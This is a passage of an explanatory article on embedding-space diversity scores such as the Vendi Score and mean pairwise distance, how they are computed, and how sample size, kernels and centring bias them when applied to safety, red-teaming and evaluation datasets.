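# Can embedding-space diversity metrics be trusted for alignment and evaluation datasets?

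## What is an embedding-space diversity score?

An embedding-space diversity score is a single number that describes how varied a collection of texts is. To compute one, a researcher runs each text through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train these models to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The score depends only on the embeddings. Researchers use such scores to compare datasets, to check whether machine-written text is more repetitive than human text, and to support claims about the data that developers use to make language models safe or to test their safety.

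No single score has become the standard. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) collected 21 scores from language research, chemistry, computer vision and other fields, and found that some names are used inconsistently. For instance, "Remote-Clique" is the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. The most common score is mean pairwise distance, which is the distance between two texts averaged over all pairs. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed another score that has become popular, an effective number of distinct texts. By this measure, a dataset with a Vendi Score of 20 is as varied as 20 texts with nothing in common.

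Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) built *emb-diversity*, a software tool that computes 22 such measures. They used it to score 1,000 lines of news text, which had a Vendi Score of about 90 and a mean pairwise distance of 0.81. The same number of lines from a mixture of news, scientific abstracts, GitHub and YouTube had a Vendi Score of about 203 and a mean pairwise distance of 0.95. The developers asked nine language researchers to try the tool, and one complained that the documentation gave little guidance on how to tell whether a difference between two datasets is meaningful. The developers have since added a section on interpretation, but the problem is not limited to their software.

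### Prompts as arrows

It helps to picture an embedding as an arrow from a fixed starting point. If each text had only two numbers, one could draw the arrows on paper. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and so the arrows sit in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but the angle between two of them means the same thing there as on paper. Cosine similarity is a measure of that angle:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

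The numerator, the inner product, is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Dividing by the arrows' lengths makes the value depend only on their directions. The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a page of documentation for an open-source embedding library, has some worked examples. "The new movie is awesome" and "The new movie is so great" have a similarity of 0.89. The first of these has a similarity of 0.05 with a sentence about a dog in a garden, and −0.05 with one about a woman watching television. The same page compares three other sentences with one another:

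| | The weather is lovely today. | It's so sunny outside! | He drove to the stadium. |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The weather is lovely today.** | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| **It's so sunny outside!** | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| **He drove to the stadium.** | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

If each sentence's embedding is drawn as an arrow, the arrows for the two weather sentences are about 48 degrees apart, and the arrow for the stadium sentence is nearly at right angles to both. Three chatbot prompts, two of them rewordings of one request and the third unrelated, would form much the same pattern.

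A table like this is a similarity matrix. It has a row and a column for every text, with 1s down the diagonal because each text is identical to itself. For 1,000 texts it holds almost half a million different pairs, and there are two main ways to summarize them. One is to average the entries. The other is to divide the matrix by the number of texts and compute its eigenvalues. To get the first eigenvalue, one finds the direction in space along which the arrows cast the longest shadows overall, then averages the squared lengths of those shadows. Each later eigenvalue comes from the best direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, until the arrows have no length left to account for. Since every arrow has length 1, the eigenvalues add up to 1 and can be read as shares.

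For the three sentences above, the shares are about 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11. The first belongs to a direction roughly between the two weather arrows, the second to a direction close to the stadium arrow, and the third to the difference between the two weather sentences. Three identical sentences would give shares of 1, 0 and 0, while three sentences whose arrows are at right angles would give a third each. Repetitive datasets therefore have a few large eigenvalues, and varied ones have many small ones.

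Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, proved an exact link with ordinary counting. If the texts fall into groups, identical within a group and wholly unrelated across groups, there are exactly as many non-zero eigenvalues as groups, and each one equals its group's share of the dataset. For example, if a dataset of ten contains six copies of one prompt, three of a second and one of a third, all unrelated to each other, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other seven are zero. Nobody has to label the groups beforehand, which is much of the appeal. Real prompts don't separate this cleanly. Rewordings have similarities of 0.67 or 0.89 rather than 1, unrelated texts have similarities slightly off zero, and the groups overlap.

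The similarities also depend on which model embeds the texts. Another page of the library's documentation, Sentence Transformers' *SentenceTransformer*, runs the same three sentences through a second model, which gives 768 numbers per text. The similarities are now 0.68, 0.05 and 0.04. The overall pattern is the same, but the stadium sentence is now slightly closer to "lovely", whereas it was slightly closer to "sunny" under the first model.

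### Why builders of safety datasets want a number

Repetition is a problem for developers in three kinds of dataset. Safety training sets pair harmful requests with the responses a developer would like, often refusals. Red-teaming sets contain prompts that people or models write to provoke unsafe behaviour, so that developers can measure it or train it away. Evaluation sets are fixed tests, and the result is usually how often the model refused. In each case the number of prompts is easy to report but not very informative, because many of the prompts may be similar.

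Suppose a test has 100 prompts. Ninety are rewordings of three requests that the model has learnt to refuse, and the other ten each ask for something different. The model refuses all ninety and five of the ten. By prompts, it refuses 95% of the time. By requests, it refuses 8 out of 13, or 62%. (The error can run the other way too, if the request that keeps coming back is one the model handles badly. But the requests that test writers repeat are probably also the ones that developers have trained against.)

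In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of prompts in a popular safety test of 520 prompts. Over 45% had at least one near-duplicate, meaning another prompt with a similarity of 0.95 or more. At a looser cut-off of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. There is no accepted threshold for "the same prompt", as they acknowledge, so the comparison with the mathematics problems is stronger evidence than either percentage alone. They conclude that such duplicates can make a model look safer than it is.

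Red-teamers have a similar worry. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, a 2025 paper on generating test prompts automatically, treats the diversity of prompts as critical to a comprehensive safety assessment. Earlier work often pursued it through word frequencies or the similarity of sentence embeddings, and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) raises the possibility that such measures miss the variation that matters. With training sets the hope is more about efficiency: Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, point to small, diverse datasets that have produced competitive models despite their size. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

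### Variety, balance and disparity

These people do not all mean the same thing by "diverse". *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found that 13% of new papers in 2024 contained "diverse" or "diversity", but that only about 60% of more than 300 papers on the subject quantified it. Nguyen and Ploeger complain that researchers seldom define the term. They give the example of a well-known evaluation dataset whose creators said it covered a diverse range of text genres, while later critics called it "hardly diverse". Without a definition and a measurement, it is hard to show that either description is wrong.

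In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) urged dataset builders to measure diversity rather than just claim it. They reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse, and found that only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Even creators who claimed the same kind of diversity implemented it differently. For example, one dataset with "diverse" weather had nine weather categories and another had three. Some creators treated size as proof of diversity, assuming that a large enough collection of images would be varied.

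Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analyzing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, looked at how ecologists, economists and energy planners use the word "diversity" and argued that they all combine three properties. Variety is how many types there are, balance is how much there is of each type, and disparity is how different the types are from one another. He considers each property necessary but none sufficient. Variety alone is not enough, because twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Disparity alone is not enough either, because an electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may well be less diverse than one that splits its supply evenly among three more similar sources.

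*SORRY-Bench*, a test of whether language models refuse unsafe requests, shows how this applies to safety data. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets into 44 topics and found them badly unbalanced, with roughly three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. Their own test has ten prompts for each topic, 440 in all, so it has a variety of 44 and perfect balance across topics. Counting topics doesn't measure disparity, though, because it treats two similar topics the same as two very different ones. They also rewrote every prompt in 20 ways, with slang, misspellings, other languages and other changes. The 8,800 added prompts clearly make the wording more diverse, but they cover the same 44 topics.

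Stirling doubted that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way, because someone has to decide how much each should count. This is a problem for embedding-space scores, which are single numbers. The formula and the embedding model determine the weighting, but people reading the score are unlikely to see it. Two datasets can have the same score when one covers many topics unevenly and the other covers a few topics evenly.

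### Diversity and coverage

Diversity in all three senses is a property of the dataset alone. Coverage is the share of a stated target, such as a list of risks or a reference dataset, that the dataset reaches, so it is undefined without a target. Friedman and Dieng make this distinction when they contrast the Vendi Score with older measures for image generators, which compare a sample with a reference collection and so define diversity as coverage of that reference. The Vendi Score needs no reference, which is convenient for safety work because nobody has a complete collection of harmful requests.

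A diversity score doesn't measure whether a dataset covers the topics a developer needs. Suppose a developer has a list of five risks. One dataset has 100 prompts about two of them, in many settings and styles. Another has five plain prompts, one per risk. The first covers 40% of the risks and the second covers 100%, yet a diversity score could easily rank the first higher, and it would not show that three risks are missing.

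Coverage figures also have a weakness, because they depend on which topics are on the list. Xie and colleagues merged the categories of ten earlier datasets, used a language model to sort the old prompts into them, and revised the list by hand whenever prompts did not fit, until four of the researchers agreed that it needed no more changes. Despite this care, a risk that none of the ten datasets touched was unlikely to get onto the list, so a dataset can cover all 44 topics without containing any prompts about that risk.

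### What trusting a score would require

Zhao and colleagues borrow their standards from measurement theory, which social scientists developed to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They apply these standards to dataset collection, and Nguyen and Ploeger apply them to diversity measures themselves. For an embedding-space score, the two standards amount to five requirements. Su and colleagues, who surveyed the 21 measures, observe that most papers use the scores and few examine them. There is now some evidence on each requirement, and each needs to be judged separately.

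Two random samples from the same dataset should get nearly the same diversity score, and a sample of 500 prompts should not score as less diverse than a sample of 5,000 just because it is smaller.

The score should rise and fall with the diversity of the dataset. For example, it should rise when a researcher replaces rewordings with new topics. The experiment with news, abstracts, GitHub and YouTube was a check of this. Both the Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance rose with every domain added, although the four domains are so different that this was an easy test.

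A diversity score should rank datasets the same way under different embedding models, provided the models are meant to capture the same thing. Zhao and colleagues recommend computing scores in several embedding spaces for this reason. Using emb-diversity, its developers compared human and machine-written essays on the same topics. The two sets were about equally diverse under a model of meaning (Vendi Scores of 89 and 84), but the human essays scored about twice as high under a model of writing style (3.3 against 1.6). These results don't conflict, because the two models measure different properties.

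A diversity score should agree with human judgment. If careful readers find one set of prompts plainly more varied than another, and the score ranks them the other way round, the disagreement needs an explanation. Human judgment is an imperfect standard, though. Su and colleagues note that it is expensive, works only for small sets of texts, and can shift with how well the texts are written.

Finally, the score should support the claim that someone draws from it. Claiming that a test covers the risks, or that a dataset will train a safer model, requires evidence about risks and trained models, not just evidence that the prompts are spread out in embedding space. Even a good result from a trained model can mislead. Almost half of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues reviewed came with a test of how well a model performed after training on them, but such a model may have improved by learning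 shortcuts in the data, without any gain in diversity.

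## How are the scores computed?

Suppose a dataset has six prompts, with three on one topic, two on another and one on a third. The cosine similarity is 1 between prompts on the same topic, because their embeddings are identical, and 0 between prompts on different topics, because their embeddings are at right angles. Real prompts are never this tidy, but we can work out every score for this example by hand. We can then compare the scores with the number of topics, which is three, or slightly fewer in effect because half of the prompts are on one topic.

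Su and colleagues sorted the 21 scores in their survey into four families. Eight distance-based scores average or add up the distances between texts, or take the largest or smallest. Six geometry-based scores measure the size of the cloud that the embeddings form, such as its volume or its spread around a centre. Five distribution-based scores measure how evenly the data fill the space, usually with an entropy. Two graph-based scores treat the texts as a network whose links are the distances. The boundaries between families are loose, and the log-determinant, for example, is geometry-based in the survey, but Su and colleagues' emb-diversity software groups it with the Vendi Score because both start from the similarity matrix.

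### Averaging the distances

Mean pairwise distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts, not counting a text paired with itself. Six prompts form 15 pairs. Four of these are pairs of identical prompts, with a cosine of 1, and the other 11 have a cosine of 0. The average cosine is therefore 4/15, and the score is 11/15, or about 0.73.

This average depends on surprisingly little. To see why, scale every embedding to length 1, call them e₁ to eₙ, and let m be their mean. Then

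m · m = (1/n²) × (sum of eᵢ · eⱼ over all i and j)

Each eᵢ · eⱼ is a cosine, so the average of all the entries in the similarity matrix, diagonal included, is the squared length of the mean embedding. In the example m is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and its squared length is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 14/36. The matrix does have 14 ones among its 36 entries. Mean pairwise distance leaves out the diagonal, but every diagonal entry is 1, so this only rescales the result:

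mean pairwise distance = n/(n − 1) × (1 − squared length of m)

So for a given number of texts, the score depends only on the length of m. If three embeddings point one way and three point the opposite way, they cancel out, so m is zero and the score is 1.2. If one embedding points each way along each of three perpendicular axes, the six also cancel out and the score is still 1.2, even though there are now six distinct prompts instead of two.

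Embeddings of real texts rarely point in opposite directions, but Friedman and Dieng showed the same weakness with a more ordinary example, in which each item has a shape and a colour. Two items have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. A set of two red circles and two blue squares has an average similarity of 0.5, counting each item's similarity to itself. A set of a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square has the same average. The second set is clearly more varied, and its Vendi Score is 2.83, compared with 2 for the first.

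Friedman and Dieng also point out that the average becomes less sensitive as diversity increases. With k unrelated topics of equal size, the average of all the cosines is 1/k. Doubling from 10 topics to 20 therefore raises the score from about 0.90 to 0.95, but doubling from 100 to 200 raises it by only about 0.005.

The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour. Five of the six prompts have an exact copy, so their nearest-neighbour distance is 0. The sixth is at a distance of 1 from everything else, so the score is 1/6. The Chamfer distance is good at exposing a dataset full of rewordings, but it doesn't measure how the texts are arranged beyond their nearest neighbours. Copying every prompt in a dataset once would reduce the score to 0, however many topics the dataset covered.

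### Measuring a volume

The log-determinant score is the logarithm of the similarity matrix's determinant. The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it is also the squared volume of a slanted box whose edges are the embeddings. Embeddings at right angles form a box of volume 1, the largest possible, so the highest possible score is 0. The box gets flatter as the embeddings get closer together.

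The similarity matrix of the six prompts, before it is divided by n, has eigenvalues 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their product, the determinant, is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. As Friedman and Dieng note, any exact duplicate makes the determinant 0. With 384-dimensional embeddings, the determinant is also 0 for any dataset of more than 384 texts, even without duplicates, because the embeddings can't span more than 384 dimensions.

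Su and colleagues followed earlier work in adding a small constant, one millionth, to every eigenvalue. With that constant, the six prompts score about −39.7; with one thousandth, they would score −18.9. Almost all of either score comes from adding the constant to the three zero eigenvalues, and very little comes from the prompts. Log-determinants are therefore comparable only between datasets of the same size, with embeddings of the same dimension and the same constant.

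### Counting effective texts

The Vendi Score starts from the similarity matrix divided by n. For the six prompts, the non-zero eigenvalues are the topics' shares of the dataset: 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Friedman and Dieng treat these as an ecologist would treat the shares of three species in a forest. One standard measure in ecology is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, and the Vendi Score is the same formula applied to the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ:

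Vendi Score = exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λₙ log λₙ))

Zero eigenvalues add nothing to the entropy inside the brackets. The entropy is 0 when one share is 1 and the rest are 0, and log k when there are k equal shares. The exponential turns log k back into k, so the score can be read as a count. For the six prompts, the entropy is about 1.011 and the score is about 2.75. If each topic had two prompts, the score would be exactly 3, so the imbalance lowers it by about 0.25.

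Friedman and Dieng proved other properties that help in interpreting the score. Merging identical texts into one with their combined weight leaves the score unchanged. Duplicating every text in a dataset therefore doesn't change its score, but does change its Chamfer distance. If two datasets of equal size have nothing in common and each scores 20, the combined dataset scores 40.

Pasarkar and Dieng extended the score to a whole family by adding a parameter q, the order:

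order-q Vendi Score = (λ₁^q + … + λₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is the entropy version above. As q grows without limit, the score approaches 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The order q controls how much small eigenvalues matter. An eigenvalue of 0.001 becomes a millionth when raised to the power 2, but about 0.5 when raised to the power 0.1. Raising q therefore shifts weight from rare texts to the dominant group.

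The table below shows this for the six prompts and two other datasets. One has 1,000 prompts, of which 990 are copies of one prompt and ten are unrelated to it and to one another. The other consists of the three sentences from Sentence Transformers' documentation, two about good weather and one about a man driving to a stadium.

| Order | Six prompts | 990 copies and ten others | Weather and stadium |
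|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.97 | 7.3 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.08 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 1.02 | 2.27 |
| infinity | 2 | 1.01 | 1.75 |

At order 1, the ten rare prompts barely affect the score. This could matter a lot for a red-teaming set, where a risk that appears once may be as important as one that appears 990 times. Low orders give rare prompts more weight, but they also give more weight to rewordings, because a reworded prompt adds a small eigenvalue too. At order 0.1, the weather and stadium sentences count as almost three separate texts, although most readers would say they contain two ideas. At order 0, the score is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which for real texts is usually as large as the number of texts or dimensions allows. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. Their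 evidence comes from image generators, so it may not apply to prompts.

### Order 2 as an average

Order 2 has a formula that needs no eigenvalues. Let M be the similarity matrix divided by n. Squaring a matrix squares its eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. The squared eigenvalues of M therefore add up to the sum of the diagonal entries of M × M. Since M is symmetric, each of those entries is the sum of the squares along one row of M. Adding up the rows gives

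λ₁² + … + λₙ² = (1/n²) × (sum of squared cosines over all i and j)

So the order-2 Vendi Score is 1 divided by the mean squared cosine over all entries of the similarity matrix, including the diagonal. The matrix for the six prompts has 14 ones and 22 zeros, so the mean is 14/36 and the score is 36/14, or about 2.57, as in the table.

The diagonal contributes 1/n to this mean, which lowers the score, but the effect shrinks as the dataset grows. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the score's limit with unlimited data as 1 divided by the expected squared similarity of two random items.

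Because the cosines are squared, slight similarities hardly count (a cosine of 0.1 adds only 0.01), but a moderate similarity between all texts lowers the score a lot. If every pair has a cosine of at least 0.5, the mean squared cosine is at least 0.25 and the score can't exceed 4, however many topics the dataset has. Squaring also removes the sign. When three embeddings point one way and three point the opposite way, every squared cosine is 1 and the order-2 score is 1. The other orders also give 1, because all the embeddings lie along a single line. This dataset has the lowest possible Vendi Score even though its mean pairwise distance is the highest possible for six texts.

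### Effective rank and centring

Some researchers describe diversity as a number of directions instead of texts. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, but it must be a whole number and a little noise can raise it. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a continuous version for signal processing. They divide the matrix's singular values, which measure how far it stretches along each direction, by their sum, then take the exponential of the entropy of the results. The covariance matrix of two strongly correlated quantities has a rank of 2 but an effective rank only slightly above 1.

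Friedman and Dieng point out that the Vendi Score is the effective rank of the similarity matrix. Many people would instead apply the effective rank formula to the table of embeddings, with one row per text, which gives a different answer. The singular values of that table, squared and divided by the number of texts n, are the eigenvalues that the Vendi Score uses. For the six prompts, the singular values are √3, √2 and 1. As shares of their sum they are 0.42, 0.34 and 0.24, which are more even than the eigenvalues 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the effective rank is 2.93 instead of 2.75. Both numbers are valid, so a paper that reports an effective rank needs to specify which matrix it used.

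The participation ratio, which is popular in neuroscience, is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If the eigenvalues add up to 1, it equals the order-2 Vendi Score. Del Giudice (2020) interprets such measures as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual data. Effective rank and the participation ratio usually move together. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines claims that language models give similar answers to open-ended questions. It notes that the two measures can diverge when there are many small eigenvalues, because effective rank is based on entropy, which is more sensitive to them.

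Researchers who use these measures often centre the data first by subtracting the mean embedding from every embedding. The usual Vendi Score does not centre the data. The difference is large enough that *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) uses separate symbols for the centred and uncentred participation ratios. For the six prompts, centring lowers the participation ratio from 2.57 to 1.81. The three topics are three points, and three points always lie in a plane, so only two directions remain after centring.

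With real embeddings, centring can raise the ratio instead. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* used centred embeddings for its main results and found lower values without centring, because the texts' shared mean direction dominated the spectrum. The diversity gains it reported appeared with or without centring.

Centring also changes what the score measures. By the first identity, mean pairwise distance equals the total variance around the mean times a factor that depends on n. A centred participation ratio divides out this total, so it measures only how evenly the variance is spread across directions. A dataset of near-identical prompts can therefore have a high centred ratio if the tiny differences between them point in many directions. The uncentred Vendi Score depends on both the amount of variation and how it is spread.

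### Choosing the similarity

The Vendi Score works with similarities other than the cosine, as long as each text has a similarity of 1 with itself and the matrix never has negative eigenvalues. Mathematicians call such a similarity function a kernel. The main alternative is the Gaussian kernel, which *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) uses for several scores:

similarity of x and y = exp(−(distance between x and y)² / 2h²)

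The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the bandwidth h sets how far apart two texts must be before they stop counting as similar. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the formula simplifies to exp(−(1 − cosine)/h²). Unlike the cosine kernel, this kernel treats opposite embeddings as very different if h is not too large.

The bandwidth can change the score more than the data do. With h = 0.5, prompts on different topics in the example have a similarity of 0.02 and the order-2 Vendi Score is 2.57, the same as with cosines. With h = 1, their similarity is 0.37 and the score is 2.12. With h = 2, their similarity is 0.78 and the score is 1.32, close to the value for six identical prompts. If the bandwidth is very small, even rewordings of the same prompt count as unrelated. With h = 0.1, two rewordings with a cosine of 0.95 have a Gaussian similarity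 of less than 0.01.

A bad bandwidth can make Vendi Scores nearly identical. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored groups of five language models, with a bandwidth set from the median of the values being compared. For one of its measures, semantic distance, the Vendi Score could in theory range from 1 to 5, but the cut-off for the 200 most diverse groups was between 1.010 and 1.020, and ordinary groups averaged between 1.009 and 1.014. The score ranked the groups in the same order as average similarity did, so the eigenvalues added nothing. The study sensibly used each Vendi Score only to rank groups within a single measure.

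Changing the kernel or bandwidth does not always change the result. *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection* (2026) compared three ways of choosing between generative models, and the same one achieved the highest Vendi Score with both the cosine and Gaussian kernels. Order-2 scores followed the same trend at bandwidths of 20, 30 and 40. But these bandwidths suit only the embeddings in that study. For embeddings of length 1, a bandwidth of 20 would give two texts as far apart as possible a similarity of 0.995.

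### DCScore and Graph Entropy

*Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed DCScore, which measures how easy it is to tell each text apart from the rest. For each text, DCScore divides its similarities to all the texts, including itself, by a constant called the temperature, takes their exponentials, and calculates the share of the total that comes from the text's similarity with itself. The score is the sum of these shares. The six prompts score 1.66 at a temperature of 1 and almost exactly 3 at 0.1. In theory the score ranges from 1 for identical texts to n for n wholly distinct ones, but it can get close to n only if the temperature is low. At a temperature of 1, which Su and colleagues used with cosines, even an enormous set of unrelated prompts would score only about 2.7.

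Graph Entropy divides each text's distances to all the other texts by their sum, computes the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up the entropies of all the texts. The six prompts score 7.68, and the maximum for six texts is 9.66. The score measures how even the distances are, so halving every distance would leave it unchanged. It is also hard to interpret. In the emb-diversity developers' test on 1,000 lines of text, news alone scored 6,898.4 and the mixture of four domains scored 6,902.2, out of a maximum of about 6,907.

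### Names that mislead

Papers use the same name for two versions of the order-2 score. Jalali, Li and Farnia (2023) introduced the score as Rényi Kernel Entropy, or RKE, in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Generative Models in Learning Multi-modal Distributions*. *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) and *SPARKE* (2025) define RKE as 1 divided by the sum of squared eigenvalues, which is 2.57 for the six prompts. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* and Su and colleagues' survey define RKE as the logarithm of that number, which is 0.94. The two versions always rank datasets in the same order, but only the version without the logarithm can be used to say that one dataset is twice as diverse as another.

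*Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (2012) computed an entropy from a normalized similarity matrix a decade before the Vendi Score. *Robust and Fast Measure of Information via Low-rank Representation* (2022) calls this family of entropies matrix-based Rényi entropy, and the Vendi Scores are its exponentials. A search for "Vendi" would miss this work.

Su and colleagues found that the simpler scores also go by inconsistent names. The sum of all pairwise distances is called "Max Dispersion" in one paper and "DistSum" in another. The geometric mean of the standard deviations along each dimension, a measure of spread, has been called both "Diversity" and "Radius". To compare results from two papers, readers need to know the formula, the kernel and its settings, the order, and whether the researchers centred the embeddings.

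### Computing time

Su and colleagues timed their scores on 10,000 embeddings of 384 numbers each. Mean pairwise distance took about 9.6 seconds, and the table gives the other times as multiples of this.

| Score | Six prompts | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| Log-determinant (constant of one millionth) | −39.7 | 0.55 |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | 2.75 | 0.03 |
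| Vendi Score, order 2 (before any logarithm) | 2.57 | 0.20 |
| DCScore (temperature of 1) | 1.66 | 0.16 |
| Graph Entropy | 7.68 | 1.13 |

Finding the eigenvalues of an n-by-n matrix takes time proportional to n³. With cosines, the Vendi Score is much faster to compute, because comparing every pair of dimensions instead of every pair of texts gives a 384-by-384 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues. For a fixed number of dimensions, the time then grows only in proportion to n. Mean pairwise distance could be faster still, since by the first identity it can be computed from the mean embedding alone.

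The Vendi shortcut doesn't work with the Gaussian kernel. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* puts the practical limit for exact Vendi Scores with this kernel at about 20,000 items, although Zhu and colleagues report times for up to 64,000 texts. For 64,000 texts, the Vendi Score took 76 seconds with inner products and 449 seconds with a Gaussian kernel, while DCScore took 112 and 117 seconds respectively. Approximating the Gaussian kernel with a fixed number of random features makes the shortcut usable again. *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection* tried this with 256, 512 and 1,024 features and found that the number made little difference to its results.

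Memory can limit the computation before running time does. A full similarity matrix for 100,000 texts has ten billion entries, which take up about 80 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. The emb-diversity developers could not compute DCScore for a dataset of that size on a machine with 200 gigabytes of memory.

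## How do sample size and dimension bias the scores?

Suppose two teams collect red-teaming prompts from the same language model with the same instructions, but one collects 100 prompts and the other 10,000. The source is equally varied, but the larger collection will almost certainly have a much higher Vendi Score, because 100 prompts miss most of what the model can write. Finite-sample bias is the systematic difference between a score on n texts and the value it would approach with unlimited texts from the same source.

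A test of 100 prompts contains at most 100 different prompts, so its low score describes the test correctly. But comparing scores between datasets of different sizes can mislead, because the difference may partly reflect size rather than the people, models or instructions that produced the data.

### An exact formula at order 2

At order 2, 1/score is the mean squared cosine over the n² entries of the similarity matrix. The n entries on the diagonal equal 1, and the other n(n − 1) compare two different texts. If the texts are independent draws from a source with a true value of V, each of those squared cosines has an expected value of 1/V. Averaging all the entries gives

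expected value of 1/score = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)/V

The formula is exact for every n. With a true value of 200, samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 texts give scores of about 67, 167 and 196. A sample whose size equals the true value gives about half that value, and getting within 5% takes roughly 19 times as many texts, or 3,800 here.

A bias of this size can make the less varied of two sources appear more varied. For example, 200 carefully written prompts from a source with a true value of 60 would score about 46, while 5,000 machine-written prompts from a source with a true value of 50 would score about 50.

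The remedy at order 2 is simple, because the 1/n comes entirely from comparing texts with themselves. Averaging the squared cosines over pairs of different texts, and leaving out the diagonal, gives an unbiased estimate of 1/V. Anyone who knows the size of a dataset can even correct a published score:

1/corrected score = (n/score − 1)/(n − 1)

For a sample of 100 texts that scores 66.9, this gives 200.

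For the six prompts in the earlier example (three on one topic, two on another and one on a third), the correction raises the score from 2.57 to 3.75. The corrected score can exceed the number of topics in the dataset because it describes the source the prompts were drawn from. If six random draws include three topics, the source probably has others. For a finished test that isn't being treated as a sample, 2.57 is the better description.

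The correction removes bias but adds noise. Suppose the source has 200 equally common, unrelated topics. Among the 4,950 pairs in a sample of 100 texts, about 25 will share a topic, give or take five, so the corrected score will often fall between 165 and 250. If no pair shares a topic, which can easily happen with ten texts, the estimate is infinite.

The correction also assumes that the texts are independent, which is often untrue of safety datasets. *SORRY-Bench*, for instance, has 9,240 prompts, but only 440 are originals and the rest are rewordings. Suppose another developer builds a dataset the same way from a source whose true value is 200, and the rewordings are so close that they count as copies. The score is about 138, the same as for the 440 originals alone. Correcting it with n = 9,240 raises it only to 140, while correcting it with n = 440 gives 200. The relevant sample size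 is the number of independent draws, so a developer who generates prompts from templates or seed examples should leave out all pairs that share a seed.

### Rows and columns

Neuroscientists have the same problem in two directions. They show an animal a limited number of pictures, and they record only some of its neurons. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun and colleagues studied the participation ratio of a table with one row per picture and one column per neuron. They found that the usual estimate approximately obeys

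expected value of 1/estimate ≈ 1/rows + 1/columns + 1/true value

The formula combines the number of pictures, the number of neurons and the true value like electrical resistors in parallel, where the smallest resistance dominates the total. With 200 pictures, 100 neurons and a true value of 50, it gives an estimate of about 29. The approximation assumes centred data, rows and columns of uniform length, and large values of all three quantities.

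Text embeddings normally need only the row correction. The column correction is meant for data such as neural recordings, where the columns are a sample from millions of neurons. An embedding model with 384 dimensions has no unobserved dimensions, and the score is defined for those 384. Without the column term, the formula matches the exact one above except for the factor 1 − 1/n, which hardly matters for large n.

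Chun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3, a language model whose layers represent each text with 4,096 numbers. They used up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the rows alone worked as well as correcting for both rows and columns, while correcting for the columns alone was no better than no correction. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, but it still followed the same overall pattern, rising towards the middle layers and then falling.

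Like dropping the diagonal, their estimator averages only over products of different rows. Centring makes the algebra longer, because every text affects the mean subtracted from every other text, and the estimator needs at least four rows. A small bias remains because dividing one unbiased estimate by another does not give an unbiased ratio. Chun and colleagues also derived a version for samples from a finite table of known size. It would suit someone who scores 5,000 of 100,000 prompts to save computing time and wants an estimate for the whole dataset.

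### Order 1 and the number of dimensions

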